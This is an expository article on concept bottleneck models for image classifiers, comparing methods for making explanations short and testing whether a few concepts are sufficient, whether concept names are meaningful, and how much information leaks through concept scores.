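| Model | CUB | ISIC2018 (balanced) | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
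| black-box model | 76.7% | 75.4% | 76.15% |
| M-CBM | 73.7% / 74.2% | 70.1% / 71.5% | 72.18% / 73.64% |
| VLG-CBM (variant) | 69.1% / 72.3% | 64.6% / 70.8% | – |
| LF-CBM | 58.1% / 71.1% | 64.3% / 67.3% | 62.20% / 69.08% |
| DN-CBM, larger CLIP model | 48.1% / 66.2% | 42.5% / 53.6% | 60.23% / 69.98% |
| DN-CBM, smaller CLIP model | 38.2% / 49.0% | 39.9% / 52.9% | 46.71% / 57.24% |

M-CBM's accuracy stays within about four points of the black-box model's on ImageNet and three on CUB. Allowing longer explanations recovers only 1.5 points on ImageNet, so most of that gap has other causes. For LF-CBM, longer explanations recover seven points on ImageNet and 13 on CUB.

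M-CBM and LF-CBM use the same backbones and the same kind of final layer, so the ten-point difference between them at an NCC of 5 on ImageNet comes from the concept layer. M-CBM takes its concepts from a network trained on the task, and they probably match the classes better than the GPT-3 concepts in LF-CBM. DN-CBM is harder to judge because it runs on CLIP, and the comparison includes no black-box model with a CLIP backbone. De Santis and colleagues suggest that a few general CLIP concepts may not be enough to identify a class.

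The comparison leaves out the original VLG-CBM, which reaches 75.8% on CUB and 73.2% on ImageNet at an NEC of 5. Srivastava and colleagues looked for each concept only in images of the classes for which the language model had suggested it, so the training labels partly reveal the class. De Santis and colleagues therefore consider the model effectively a black box. For their own variant, they looked for every concept in every image. It reaches only 69.1% on CUB, even with an NCC of 5, which is a looser limit than an NEC of 5. They estimated that labelling ImageNet this way would take about 300 days on one graphics processor.

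### Five concepts per class or five in all

Another way to get short explanations is to keep the dense layer and shorten the concept list. If a model has only five concepts, no explanation can have more than five entries. LM4CV takes this approach, and Srivastava and colleagues compared it with sparse layers at an NEC of 5. All the models in the table use the same small CLIP backbone. LaBo has no setting for sparsity, so Srivastava and colleagues fitted a sparse layer to its concept scores.

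| Model at NEC = 5 | Concepts available | CIFAR-10 | CUB | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM4CV, dense layer | five in all | 53.72% | 3.63% | 3.77% |
| LaBo, refitted sparse layer | long list | 78.69% | 41.97% | 24.27% |
| LF-CBM, sparse layer | long list | 84.05% | 31.35% | 52.88% |
| VLG-CBM, sparse layer | long list | 88.55% | 60.38% | 59.74% |

On ImageNet, each of these layers has 5,000 nonzero weights. LM4CV's layer connects the same five concepts to every class, so the model has to tell a thousand classes apart with five numbers per image. A sparse layer can use one set of five concepts for the pineapple and another for the modem. The difference is smaller on CIFAR-10, where even a sparse layer can use at most 50 concepts.

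LM4CV is more accurate with longer lists of concepts. But averaged over lists of 5 to 30 concepts, its accuracy on ImageNet is 26.65%, compared with 62.24% for LF-CBM.

LaBo's results show that a sparse layer doesn't guarantee good accuracy either. LaBo beats LF-CBM on the birds but is less than half as accurate on ImageNet. Its concepts were selected for a dense layer that can add up thousands of weak signals, and five of them may carry little information about a class.

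### Selecting concepts for each image

The elastic net fixes each class's concepts for all images. This keeps the explanation of any one class short, but different classes use different concepts, and together they use most of the list. *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (2024) reported that sparse weights barely reduce the number of concepts used across all classes. The final version, *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (Schrodi, Schur and colleagues, 2025), defines a concept as active for an image if its score isn't zero and at least one class has a nonzero weight for it. On average, an ImageNet photograph activates 4,238 of LF-CBM's concepts, or 94%. For VLG-CBM at an NEC of 5, the average is 3,019, or 70%.

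The second figure is high because even a few concepts per class add up to many across all classes. If five of VLG-CBM's roughly 4,300 concepts were picked at random for each of 1,000 classes, about 69% of the concepts would be picked at least once. Concept scores are almost never exactly zero, so nearly every concept with a nonzero weight is active for every image.

How much this matters depends on the user's goal. LF-CBM's explanation of one class score still has about 30 entries, and a comparison with one rival class has at most about 60. The thousands of other concepts affect only classes the user isn't considering. They matter more to someone who wants to explain the exact probability, since the softmax uses every class score. They also matter more to someone who edits a concept, since the edit may change the scores of many classes at once.

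Schrodi and colleagues reduce the number with a gate between the concept scores and the final layer. They first split the backbone's feature vectors into recurring components, which serve as concepts, without using any list of names. For each image, the model then takes four steps:

1. It computes the cosine similarity between the image's feature vector and each concept's vector.
2. It subtracts an offset from each similarity. The offsets are learned during training and differ between concepts.
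3. It keeps the $k$ largest results and sets all the others to zero. This step is the top-K gate.
4. It passes the results to a final layer fitted with the elastic net.

With $\pi$ for the gated scores and $o$ for the offsets, this is

$$\pi(x)=\operatorname{TopK}_k\bigl(\operatorname{sim}(x)-o\bigr),\qquad s=W\,\pi(x)+b$$

The class score is still an exact sum of contributions, but at most $k$ of them can be nonzero. Schrodi and colleagues also tried two gates that keep every concept above its offset. With those gates, the number of active concepts depends on several penalties, while the top-K gate sets it directly. All the models in the table use a newer, more accurate version of ResNet-50, so their accuracies are higher than those above.

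| Model on ImageNet | Active concepts per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| black-box model | – | 80.9% |
| Schrodi and colleagues' model, no gate | 3,000 | 79.80% |
| the same model, top-K gate | 42 | 79.32% |
| VLG-CBM at NEC = 5 | 3,019 | 78.78% |
| LF-CBM | 4,238 | 78.09% |

The gate removes 98.6% of the active concepts and lowers accuracy by about half a percentage point. On CUB, accuracy falls by 0.2 points, but about a third of the concepts stay active. On Places365, accuracy falls by 1.2 points and 9% of the concepts stay active.

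The gate nearly removes absent features from the explanation, because a concept that it sets to zero contributes nothing. An entry like "NOT red breast" can appear only if the gate keeps a negative score. This makes explanations easier to read, but the model loses evidence that can separate similar species. The gate selects the concepts with the highest scores, not those with the largest contributions. Some of the 42 may have no weight for the predicted class, so its explanation can be much shorter.

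In early experiments, the models relied too heavily on a single concept, which made their explanations too concise. Schrodi and colleagues therefore randomly dropped concepts during training to spread the decision over more of them, which sometimes also improved accuracy.

Selecting concepts separately for each image can make explanations concise even when the final layer is dense. *Concepts from Representations* (Gong, Zhang and Dou, 2026) uses orthogonal matching pursuit to rebuild each CLIP image vector from a few concept vectors. The procedure picks the concept that best matches the image vector, fits it, and repeats this on what is left over, up to a fixed number of concepts. The model discards the final remainder and classifies the rebuilt vector. Every class can have a weight for every concept, but an explanation includes only the concepts selected for that image.

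With a large CLIP backbone, this model reached 84.48% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 83.90% for a linear classifier on the original image vectors. Over eleven datasets it averaged 86.97%, compared with 87.38% for the linear classifier. Selecting concepts for each image therefore reduced accuracy very little, if at all. However, the procedure selects concepts that describe the whole image, and these may not be the ones that distinguish its class from others.

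### Putting the concepts in order

A top-K gate uses the same number of concepts for every image, easy or hard. Some recent models instead put the concepts in a fixed order and train the final layer to predict from the first ones in that order, however many are used.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models*, choose the order before training. At each step they add the concept $c$ with the highest value of

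$$I(c;y)-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{c'\in S}I(c;c')$$

Here $S$ is the set of concepts already chosen, $y$ is the class, and $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. The first term rewards concepts that help identify the class, and the second penalises overlap with earlier choices. Once "has red breast" has been chosen, "has red chest" adds almost no information, so a concept about the beak may be chosen next.

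The model has separate linear layers for the first 8 concepts, the first 16, the first 32 and so on, all trained together. Chen and colleagues report that it performs about as well as models trained separately for each length. A smaller version uses a single set of weights and can stop after any number of concepts, but is slightly less accurate. All classes share the same first eight concepts, so versions that use few concepts have the same difficulty as LM4CV when there are many classes.

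Chen and colleagues also argue that ordering the concepts makes a wrong prediction easier to correct. A person checks the concepts from the top and stops once the prediction is right, and they describe the expected effort as logarithmic in the number of concepts, $K$. Their theorem gives this result only if the chance of needing another level falls as fast as the levels grow. On CUB, they found that the chance fell much more slowly, to 0.9636 of its previous value at each level. If each level doubles the number of concepts, as in their example, the theorem implies that the effort grows roughly as $K^{0.95}$, which is hardly better than checking every concept.

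AnyBottle, from October 2026, uses a black-box classifier, the teacher, to learn the order of its concepts. Each round adds a concept that helps explain what the chosen ones still miss. Stammer and colleagues narrow the search to concepts that are active in the parts of an input where the teacher finds evidence and the current model does not. In one run, the eleventh round added a toothed chain, which helped with chainsaws, and the fifteenth added small spheres, which helped with golf balls. Without this narrowing and a further filter on the candidates, the average model needed 191 concepts instead of 145, and its accuracy was 1.3 points below the teacher's instead of 0.4.

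The final layer is then trained with nested dropout. At each training step, the program draws a random length, sets every concept after that point in the order to zero, and updates the weights. The layer learns to classify from the first 5 concepts, the first 50 or all of them. For a new image, the model adds concepts in order, skips those that are barely active, and stops once one class passes a chosen probability. This is why AnyBottle needed far fewer concepts for the gorilla than for the polar bear in the earlier examples. The explanation is complete because the model used no other concepts for that prediction. But because the stopping rule depends on confidence, the model can also stop early on a wrong answer that later concepts would have corrected.

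AnyBottle matched or exceeded its teacher's accuracy on four of six image datasets and came within two points on the other two. Accuracy can suffer much more with a poor teacher. In one test on news topics, the teacher was a language model not trained for the task. AnyBottle chose 30 concepts and reached 70.5%, slightly more than the teacher, while a linear classifier trained on the true labels with 9,710 concepts reached 88.3%. On sentences from medical abstracts, AnyBottle reached 43.8% with 23 concepts, and the linear classifier reached 70.9% with 7,853. AnyBottle selects concepts to reproduce the teacher, so it is unlikely to choose useful concepts that the teacher ignores.

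### Contributions are sparser than activations

All these methods change the model. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) instead measured how concentrated the contributions already are in an ordinary network. They studied the channels (unnamed internal features) of ResNet-50 on 50,000 ImageNet photographs.

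The later layers of such a network aren't linear, so a contribution is no longer a weight times a score. Melander and colleagues used integrated gradients, which averages the effect of a small change in a channel over a series of steps from a baseline to the actual input. The contributions then add up to the output being explained, which was the highest class score. The contributions were sparser than the activations at every layer examined, and became sparser towards the output. Many channels respond to something in the photograph that has little effect on the predicted class.

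The measure behind this finding is the Hoyer index, which is 0 when all $d$ channels are equal and 1 when only one is nonzero. It is a rescaled version of $N_2$, the inverse of the summed squared shares:

$$\text{Hoyer}=\frac{\sqrt{d}-\sqrt{N_2}}{\sqrt{d}-1}$$

It therefore has the same weakness as $N_2$ and barely changes when there is a long tail. The earlier made-up explanation, in which one concept accounts for half of the total and 500 others share the rest, has an index of 0.95. The finding shows that a few channels dominate, but not that a short list would cover most of the class score.

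Part of the difference may also come from cancellation. Melander and colleagues sum each channel's values over all positions in the image. Activations are never negative, so only contributions can cancel in this sum. In early layers, channels with large positive contributions also tended to have large negative ones. Cancellation is less likely to explain the difference in later layers, where this correlation weakens.

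This resembles the earlier result for FaCT, where far fewer concepts account for a class than are active in the image. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also found that ImageNet accuracy rises with the number of active concepts, and that earlier layers need more of them to reach the same accuracy. Since all 1,000 classes share the active concepts, a model can keep many of them for accuracy and still give a fairly short explanation of one class.

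To find channels that contribute together, Melander and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the contributions, which grouped the channels into recurring patterns called modes. These modes matched individual classes more closely than modes built from activations did, especially in the middle of the network. To test whether the network depended on them, the researchers removed 2% of the channels, chosen by their importance in the two modes most closely tied to the class "black widow". The network lost most of its ability to recognise black widows, but its accuracy on other classes hardly changed. In ViT-B, an image network with a different design, contributions were again sparser than activations, but removing channels worked less well.

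## When a few concepts are enough to settle the decision

An explanation that lists five concepts may mean that those five settled the prediction, or only that the chart was limited to five, as with LaBo's bird photographs. Concepts left off the chart are still in the model, so researchers test whether a short list is enough by removing the others and checking whether the model still works.

### Keeping only the largest weights

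In the test mentioned earlier, Wong and colleagues removed a dense layer's highest-weighted features. They also tested the reverse, keeping only those features (ten for images and five for text), and ran both tests on a sparse layer fitted to the same features. They were concerned with the kind of short list that lenders give as the "principal reasons" for a credit decision.

| Task | Dense: all | Dense: top only | Dense: rest only | Sparse: all | Sparse: top only | Sparse: rest only |
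|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| film reviews | 91.51% | 53.10% | 91.28% | 90.37% | 90.37% | 50.92% |
| obscene comments | 80.41% | 50.03% | 50.00% | 77.32% | 72.39% | 50.00% |
| ImageNet | 74.03% | 58.46% | 55.22% | 72.24% | 69.78% | 10.84% |
| ten kinds of scene | 83.30% | 83.60% | 81.20% | 77.40% | 77.40% | 10.00% |

With only its five highest-weighted features, the dense layer classified film reviews as positive or negative barely more accurately than guessing, which is right about 50% of the time. A chart of those five features would therefore show features that were not enough for the layer's decisions and, as the removal test showed, not necessary for them either. The sparse layer lost no accuracy when it kept only its top five.

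The scenes are an exception. The dense layer was as accurate with ten features per class as with all of them, so a few features can be enough to match a dense layer's full accuracy. But it was almost as accurate without those ten, so other features could replace them. The full and pruned layers could also make different decisions despite their similar accuracy. Their error rates were 16.7% and 16.4%, so they could disagree on up to a third of the images if their errors fell on different ones.

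Features can be informative even when the result is near 50%. For obscene comments, the dense layer failed both with only the top five features and with only the others. The pruned layers probably gave nearly every comment the same label because the remaining sum nearly always fell on one side of the original threshold. The test shows whether part of the sum can produce the decision with the existing weights and bias. A new layer fitted to the same five features might do much better.

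On the CUB bird photographs, Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five largest weights for each species and counted how many predictions differed from the original model's.

| Model | Weights per species before pruning | Decisions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| VLG-CBM | 5 on average | 0.12% |
| LF-CBM | 25 to 35 | 49.21% |
| LaBo | one for every concept | 81.40% |
| LM4CV | one for every concept | 98.34% |

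VLG-CBM's low figure was almost guaranteed because its layer already averaged five weights per species. Pruning affected only the species with more than five, and it changed the label of about seven of some 5,790 photographs. LF-CBM's figure is more informative because its layer is also sparse, yet half of its decisions changed when it lost all but five weights per species. Sparsity therefore makes a five-item list sufficient only when the layer has about five weights per species to begin with.

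The figures for the two dense models are probably too high. LM4CV's is close to the 99.5% that random guessing among 200 species would produce. Deleting a weight sets a contribution to zero, and zero stands for an average image only if the concept scores are centred. LaBo's scores are not. They all lie near a common level $m$, so after pruning, a species' score is roughly $m$ times the sum of its five remaining weights. The species with the largest sum could then win on most photographs, whatever they show. A fairer test would move the average contribution of each deleted concept into the bias:

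$$b'_j = b_j + \sum_{k\ \text{deleted}} w_{jk}\,\bar{c}_k$$

Here $\bar{c}_k$ is the concept's average score over the training data. Srivastava and colleagues do not describe this correction. It would change nothing for LF-CBM and VLG-CBM, since their average concept scores are zero.

### Why the largest weights may be the wrong ones

Both tests rank features or concepts by weight, so a class keeps the same ones for every image. A user sees each concept's contribution, which is its weight multiplied by its score on the image. Suppose one concept has a weight of 1.0 and a score of 0.1, and another has a weight of 0.3 and a score of 7.0. Pruning by weight favours the first, although it contributes only 0.1 and the second contributes 2.1. It can also leave a varied class, such as ImageNet's pineapples, without concepts for some of its images.

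A model could therefore fail these tests even if the five largest contributions to each image are enough to settle the decision. Neither paper checked whether they are. Subhash and colleagues describe tests that would check this. The tests rank the features separately for each input, keep a top share, set the rest to a baseline and compare the outputs. Some versions average the result over different numbers of kept features, which avoids having to choose one number.

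Even the largest contribution may not decide the prediction. In the made-up shrike example, the great grey shrike led the loggerhead by 1.7. The next table shows the lead when only some concepts keep their scores and the rest are set to zero, their training average.

| Concepts kept | Lead of the great grey shrike |
|---|---|
| none | −0.2 |
| black eye mask | 0.0 |
| pale grey back | +1.9 |
| all except the pale grey back | −0.4 |
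| all four | +1.7 |

The mask contributes most to the great grey shrike's score, but on its own it leaves a tie with the loggerhead. The pale back is enough by itself to produce the great grey shrike prediction, and without it the prediction changes to the loggerhead. An explanation of this decision could therefore list only the pale back, even though the mask is at the top of the usual list.

Language models provide similar evidence. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) searches a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, for the smallest set of internal components that reproduces a prediction when everything else at that position is set to zero. These sets had between two and 21 components, out of tens of thousands. In the model that needed 21, an equally large set of top-ranked components reproduced only 1% of the predictions. The search failed to find a sufficient set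 for 49 of that model's 150 predictions, so the small sizes describe only the predictions where it succeeded.

### The Sparse Explanation Value

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models*, turn this idea into a measure for classifiers with two outcomes. Their Sparse Explanation Value (SEV) compares a case with a reference that gets the opposite prediction, such as an average member of the population. It has two versions:

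- SEV+ starts from the reference. It is the smallest number of features that must take the case's values before the model gives the case's prediction.
- SEV− starts from the case. It is the smallest number of features that must take the reference's values before the prediction changes.

In their example, a model rates a loan applicant with three features as high-risk. A made-up points system gives the same results as the model. A loan over $10,000 counts for 3 points, renting for 2, and a high-school education for 2, and anyone above 2.5 points is high-risk.

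| Housing | Loan | Education | Points | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| renting | over $10,000 | high school | 7 | high (the applicant) |
| renting | $5,000–10,000 | high school | 4 | high |
| mortgage | over $10,000 | bachelor's degree | 3 | high |
| mortgage | $5,000–10,000 | high school | 2 | low |
| mortgage | $5,000–10,000 | bachelor's degree | 0 | low (the reference) |

The large loan is enough to make an otherwise typical person high-risk, so SEV+ is 1. But a smaller loan alone wouldn't change this applicant's rating, because renting and a high-school education still add up to 4 points. Two features have to change, so SEV− is 2. An explanation needs all three features to cover 95% of the points, as the coverage count NCC would require.

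In general, the program has to search through combinations of features. For a linear final layer and two classes it only has to sort them. Let $d_k=(w_{jk}-w_{lk})\,c_k$ be the amount that concept $k$ adds to the lead of class $j$ over class $l$, and let $d_0=b_j-b_l$. With the average image as the reference and $d_{(1)}, d_{(2)}, \dots$ in descending order,

$$\text{SEV}^+=\min\Bigl\{n: d_0+\sum_{i=1}^{n}d_{(i)}>0\Bigr\},\qquad \text{SEV}^-=\min\Bigl\{n:\sum_{i=1}^{n}d_{(i)}> d_0+\sum_k d_k\Bigr\}$$

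Either number can be 1 even if no weight in the layer is zero.

Sun and colleagues found low values in ordinary models. On a German credit dataset with 20 features, a logistic regression with a squared penalty averaged an SEV+ of 1.00 and an SEV− of 1.74. A penalty on absolute weights lowered the average SEV− to 1.29. Values were higher on a dataset of home-equity loans, where changing a boosted-tree model's prediction took about four features on average.

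They also trained models specifically for low values, with little loss of accuracy. The table shows linear models that predict whether a person has a high income.

| Training | Coefficients equal to zero | Average SEV+ |
|---|---|---|
| penalty on absolute weights | 87.9% | 1.95 |
| penalty on squared weights | almost none | 2.30 |
| optimised for SEV+ (two methods) | none | 1.00 |

The sparse model in this table needs more features per decision than the two optimised models, which have no zero coefficients at all. One of the training methods explains why. It minimises the product, over all features, of

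$$\left|\frac{g}{\beta_j}\right|$$

where $g$ is the reference's score, measured from the decision threshold, and $\beta_j$ is the coefficient of feature $j$. This ratio is how far feature $j$ would have to move, by itself, to change the reference's prediction. A coefficient of zero would make it infinite, so the method pushes coefficients away from zero.

The ratio also shrinks as $g$ approaches zero, because the reference is then already close to getting the other prediction. The other training method penalises the reference's probability only above a limit. With Sun and colleagues' example margin, that limit is 0.45, and the threshold is 0.5. For a reference at the limit, any feature that adds slightly more than 0.2 to the log-odds changes the prediction. An SEV+ of 1 can therefore mean either that one feature is very strong or that the reference was already close to the threshold.

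SEV− depends on the reference too. In a linear model, resetting feature $k$ from $x_k$ to the reference value $r_k$ changes the score by $w_k(x_k-r_k)$. A more distant reference makes these changes larger, while the score they must offset stays the same, so fewer of them are needed to reverse the decision. *Improving Decision Sparsity* (Sun, Wang and Rudin, 2024) gives the example of a 21-year-old who would get a loan with 15 years of credit history instead of three. The explanation has one feature, but it describes someone who first borrowed at age six. For another applicant, a slightly different reference reduced the number of features from three to two.

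Concept scores have the same problem. A bird with a pale grey back and an average score on every other concept may not resemble any real bird, so the model's answer for it may not be meaningful.

### Sets with no concept to spare

SEV reports the size of the smallest set. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) look for every minimal set, meaning one from which no concept can be dropped. A minimal set is sufficient if the prediction stays the same when everything outside the set is erased, and contrastive if erasing the set changes the prediction.

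The loan applicant has two minimal sufficient sets, one containing only the large loan and the other containing renting and the high-school education. Each contrastive set must include at least one feature from each of these, because the rating stays the same if either sufficient set is left intact. The two contrastive sets therefore combine the large loan with either renting or the education. Canizales and colleagues use this relationship in one of their search methods to find both kinds of set together.

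Canizales and colleagues' stricter definition of sufficiency requires the prediction to stay the same whether someone erases all or only some of the other concepts, in any combination. With many concepts, checking every combination is impossible, so they assume that restoring a concept never changes the prediction away from the original one. Under that assumption, a single check with all the other concepts erased is enough. They report evidence that their networks mostly behave this way.

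The assumption can easily fail in a linear layer with negative contributions. Suppose the bias difference is −0.5 and three concepts contribute +1.0, −1.2 and +3.0, for a total lead of 2.3. The first concept alone gives a lead of 0.5, so it passes the single check. Restoring only the second concept changes the lead to −0.7, so the set containing just the first concept fails the strict definition.

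The assumption is unnecessary for a linear layer. The worst case for a set is erasing every positive contribution outside it while keeping the negative ones. A set is therefore sufficient in the strict sense exactly when the positive contributions outside it add up to less than the lead.

Canizales and colleagues tested image classifiers without a concept layer on everyday objects and satellite images. They took 150 to 300 concept directions from CLIP's text encoder and erased a concept by removing the component of the image's feature vector in that direction. "Harbour" alone was enough to explain some images of ships, and "forest" some images of deer. In most of the groups they examined, such as all correctly labelled cars, ten or fewer sets of concepts were enough to explain all the images.

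Sets of one or two concepts applied to more images than longer sets did. This is partly expected, because two images share a long set only if every concept in it matches, but it is still good evidence that a very short set can settle an image classifier's decision. However, no single set is the reason for a prediction. For the correctly labelled cars, one combination of search and erasure methods found an average of 548 minimal sufficient sets per photograph.

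*ReCBM* (2026) applies a similar idea to a whole task. It searches for a small group of concepts from which the model can predict the rest, and accepts a group only if the accuracy and the concept predictions on validation data are at least as good as with all concepts. The size of the group is the number of concepts a person would have to check for the task, but a single image may need far fewer.

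### Letting the other features vary

Erasing a feature replaces it with one fixed value. Effective complexity, from Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020), in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, lets the feature vary instead. One ranks the features by the size of their attributions, fixes the top $k$ at their actual values, and draws the others at random. The effective complexity is the smallest $k$ for which the expected change in the output stays below a chosen tolerance $\epsilon$:

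$$k^*=\min\Bigl\{k:\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(y^*,f(x))\mid x_{M_k}\bigr]<\epsilon\Bigr\}$$

Here $y^*$ is the original output, $\ell$ is a loss, and $x_{M_k}$ are the values of the top $k$ features.

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez demonstrate effective complexity on a news item about men accused of plotting a coup in Equatorial Guinea. Three attribution methods each gave nonzero values to 25 words, but the effective complexity was 17 for plain gradients, 13 for gradients multiplied by the input, and 6 for integrated gradients. When they kept the words each method had chosen and replaced the rest with random ones, the classifier kept its original topic in 75% to 77% of the trials for all three methods. Six words did about as well as 17, though each set failed to preserve the answer about a quarter of the time.

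For a linear layer with standardised, independent concept scores, the effect of the random draws has a simple form. If the concepts in a set $M$ stay fixed, the lead of class $j$ over class $l$ has

$$\text{mean } d_0+\sum_{k\in M}d_k \qquad\text{and variance}\quad \sum_{k\notin M}(w_{jk}-w_{lk})^2$$

The variance depends on the concepts' weights, not their contributions. A concept with an average score contributes nothing to the prediction for this image, but if its weight is large, a change in its score could change the decision.

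In the shrike example, fixing only the mask gives an average lead of 0.0 with a standard deviation of 1.5, so the prediction is a coin toss. Fixing the pale back as well raises the lead to 2.1 and lowers the standard deviation to 0.4, so the effective complexity is two at any reasonable tolerance. But ranking the concepts by what they add to the lead puts the pale back first, and fixing it alone is enough, with a lead of 1.9 and a standard deviation of 0.4. The effective complexity therefore depends on the ranking as well as on the model.

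*DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of explanations for models that read documents, still uses the measure but divides it by the total number of features. A value of 0.1 can then mean five features out of 50 or 50 out of 500, which is a big difference for a reader.

### Does a concise explanation need a sparse layer?

The argument that a few concepts can't explain a dense layer's prediction has three premises: the layer connects each class to nearly every concept, a connected concept contributes to every prediction, and an explanation has to include nearly everything that contributes.

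A dense layer connects each class to nearly every concept, but the list of concepts may be short. The five-concept version of LM4CV always gives short explanations, though it is much less accurate.

The model may switch off a connected concept for some images, as AnyBottle does with an ordinary linear layer, so the concept doesn't contribute to every prediction. In examples from Stammer and colleagues, three concepts were enough to pass 90% confidence for a photograph of a boxer dog, while a harder photograph of a polar bear needed five to pass 50%. These explanations are short and complete without a sparse layer, at least for image classifiers designed this way.

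Whether an explanation has to include every contribution depends on what someone wants explained. Suppose the 1,000 normally distributed contributions in the earlier model of a diffuse explanation are contributions to one class's lead over another, and the two classes are tied for an average image. If each contribution has a standard deviation of 1, a typical lead is about $\sqrt{1000}\approx 32$.

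| What the concepts have to do | Concepts needed |
|---|---|
| cover 95% of the absolute total | about 750 |
| guarantee the decision, whichever others someone erases | about 350 |
| reverse the decision when someone resets them to average | about 13 |
| produce the decision on an otherwise average image | 1 |

Thirteen concepts can reverse the decision because the positive contributions (about 415) and the negative ones (about −383) nearly cancel, leaving a lead of about 32. The 13 largest positive contributions add up to about 33, which is more than the lead but only 4% of the total absolute contribution. A prediction can therefore be extremely diffuse even when changing a few concepts would change the answer.

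So the claim holds for explanations that account for a class score, provided the concept list is long and the scores are rarely zero, but not for explanations of what would settle or reverse a decision. Sun and colleagues provide the clearest evidence for this, but their results come from tables of financial, medical and criminal records with two possible outcomes. They consider SEV most relevant to tabular data, where each feature has its own meaning.

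Concept bottleneck models for images may well need more concepts per decision. If a list describes one cue in twelve ways, resetting one leaves the other eleven in place. With 200 species, a concept that raises the right species' score above the runner-up's may raise a third species' score even higher. Measuring this for a linear layer would take little more than sorting the concept contributions for each pair of classes.

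A sparse layer with five nonzero weights per class also lets a user read every concept that affects the comparison of two classes, which a short deciding set doesn't. If the layer is dense, someone has to choose which sufficient set to show, and when a photograph has hundreds of such sets, it is easy to pick one that makes the model look sensible.

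## Short explanations whose concepts do not mean what they say

The measures and tests so far don't check whether a concept's name describes what its score responds to. A list of five concepts can account for a whole class score, and determine the decision, even if the names are wrong. A reader who sees "black mask across eyes: +4.64" will assume that the model found a mask, but the number only means that the concept's score and its weight had the same sign and a large product.

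### Information that the name leaves out

According to *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, a concept bottleneck leaks when its concept layer passes on class information that the concept labels do not contain. Suppose that all great grey and loggerhead shrikes have a black mask, and that a model scores the mask at 2.3 on great greys and 2.0 on loggerheads. A person would label the mask as present in both, so the label can't separate the two species, but a final layer trained on the scores will use the difference between them.

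*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) uses the term task leakage for this and defines it with mutual information:

$$I(\hat C;Y) > I(C;Y)$$

Here $\hat C$ is the concept score, $C$ the true label and $Y$ the class. If the two shrikes are equally common, the score carries one bit of information about the species and the label carries none. A score can also leak information about other concepts, for example when the "red breast" score depends on the colour of the legs.

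Hard concept bottleneck models, described in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), round each score to "present" or "absent" before the final layer uses it. This rounding would remove the leak in the shrike example, but it fails when the training labels themselves depend on the species.

Accuracy alone can't reveal leakage, so researchers make the concepts meaningless and measure how much accuracy remains. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* shuffles the concept labels among the training images and retrains the model. The labels keep their frequencies and correlations but no longer describe the images, so any accuracy above chance must come from something other than the concepts' meaning. The paper's own model showed no sign of leakage in this test. Other researchers replace the concepts with random directions or random words.

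### What a dense layer can do with random concepts

Srivastava and colleagues proved that a dense final layer can do well without meaningful concepts. Let the backbone produce $d$ features with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, whose largest eigenvalue is $\lambda_{\max}$. Instead of training the concept layer, draw all its weights from a standard normal distribution, which gives $k$ random "concepts". Now take any linear classifier on the original features, $f(z)=w^\top z+b$. The best dense layer on the random concepts approximates it with an expected squared error of

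$$E(k)\le\begin{cases}\lambda_{\max}\left(1-\dfrac{k}{d}\right)\lVert w\rVert^2 & \text{if } k<d\\[2mm] 0 & \text{if } k\ge d\end{cases}$$

The proof is a projection. Each concept score is a product $v_i^\top z$ with a random vector $v_i$. A final layer with weights $u_i$ therefore computes

$$\sum_i u_i\,v_i^\top z=\Bigl(\sum_i u_iv_i\Bigr)^{\!\top} z$$

so it can replace $w$ with any combination of the random vectors. Projecting $w$ onto the space they span leaves a remainder. Since the random space has no preferred orientation, it captures on average a share $k/d$ of the squared length of $w$ and misses the rest. The mean squared error in the class score is at most $\lambda_{\max}$ times the squared length of the remainder, since the bias corrects any constant error. Once $k$ reaches $d$, the random vectors span the whole feature space and nothing remains.

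A backbone with two features shows this. Let the classifier compute $3z_1+z_2$ for some bird, and let the two meaningless concepts be "pizza" $=z_1+z_2$ and "lawsuit" $=z_1-z_2$. Then

$$2\times\text{pizza}+1\times\text{lawsuit}=3z_1+z_2$$

The concept model gives exactly the original score and explains it with the concepts "pizza" and "lawsuit". With "pizza" alone, the closest approximation is $2z_1+2z_2$, which misses 2 of the 10 units of squared length in $w=(3,1)$. With "lawsuit" alone, the closest approximation misses 8. The average miss is 5, half of the squared length, as the theorem gives for $k=1$ and $d=2$.

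The exact case holds for any $d$ linearly independent directions, whether they are random or have sensible names. LF-CBM's ImageNet concepts, for example, outnumber its backbone's features. If they span the feature space, a dense layer on them can match any linear classifier on the features, so high accuracy would not be evidence that the names are right.

The dense layer often needs far fewer concepts than the theorem suggests. In *Concept Flow Models*, Wang and Paschke (2026) compared LaBo's selected concepts with random dictionary phrases, using dense final layers and a version of CLIP with 512 features.

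| Dataset | Concepts | Random phrases | LaBo's concepts | Classifier on the features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60 | 89.20% | 90.93% | 94.59% |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 68.50% | 70.98% | 77.53% |
| UCF-101 (human actions) | 202 | 79.15% | 84.62% | 95.00% |
| CUB (birds) | 400 | 52.23% | 65.13% | 71.68% |
| TinyImageNet | 400 | 68.78% | 69.86% | 75.25% |

With 60 concepts and 512 features, the theorem's worst-case bound still allows 88% of the maximum error. But a classifier can choose the right class without reproducing the original scores. Ten classes differ along only a few directions, so 60 random measurements can separate them. The meaningful concepts add less than six points on four of the five datasets and make a big difference only on the bird dataset.

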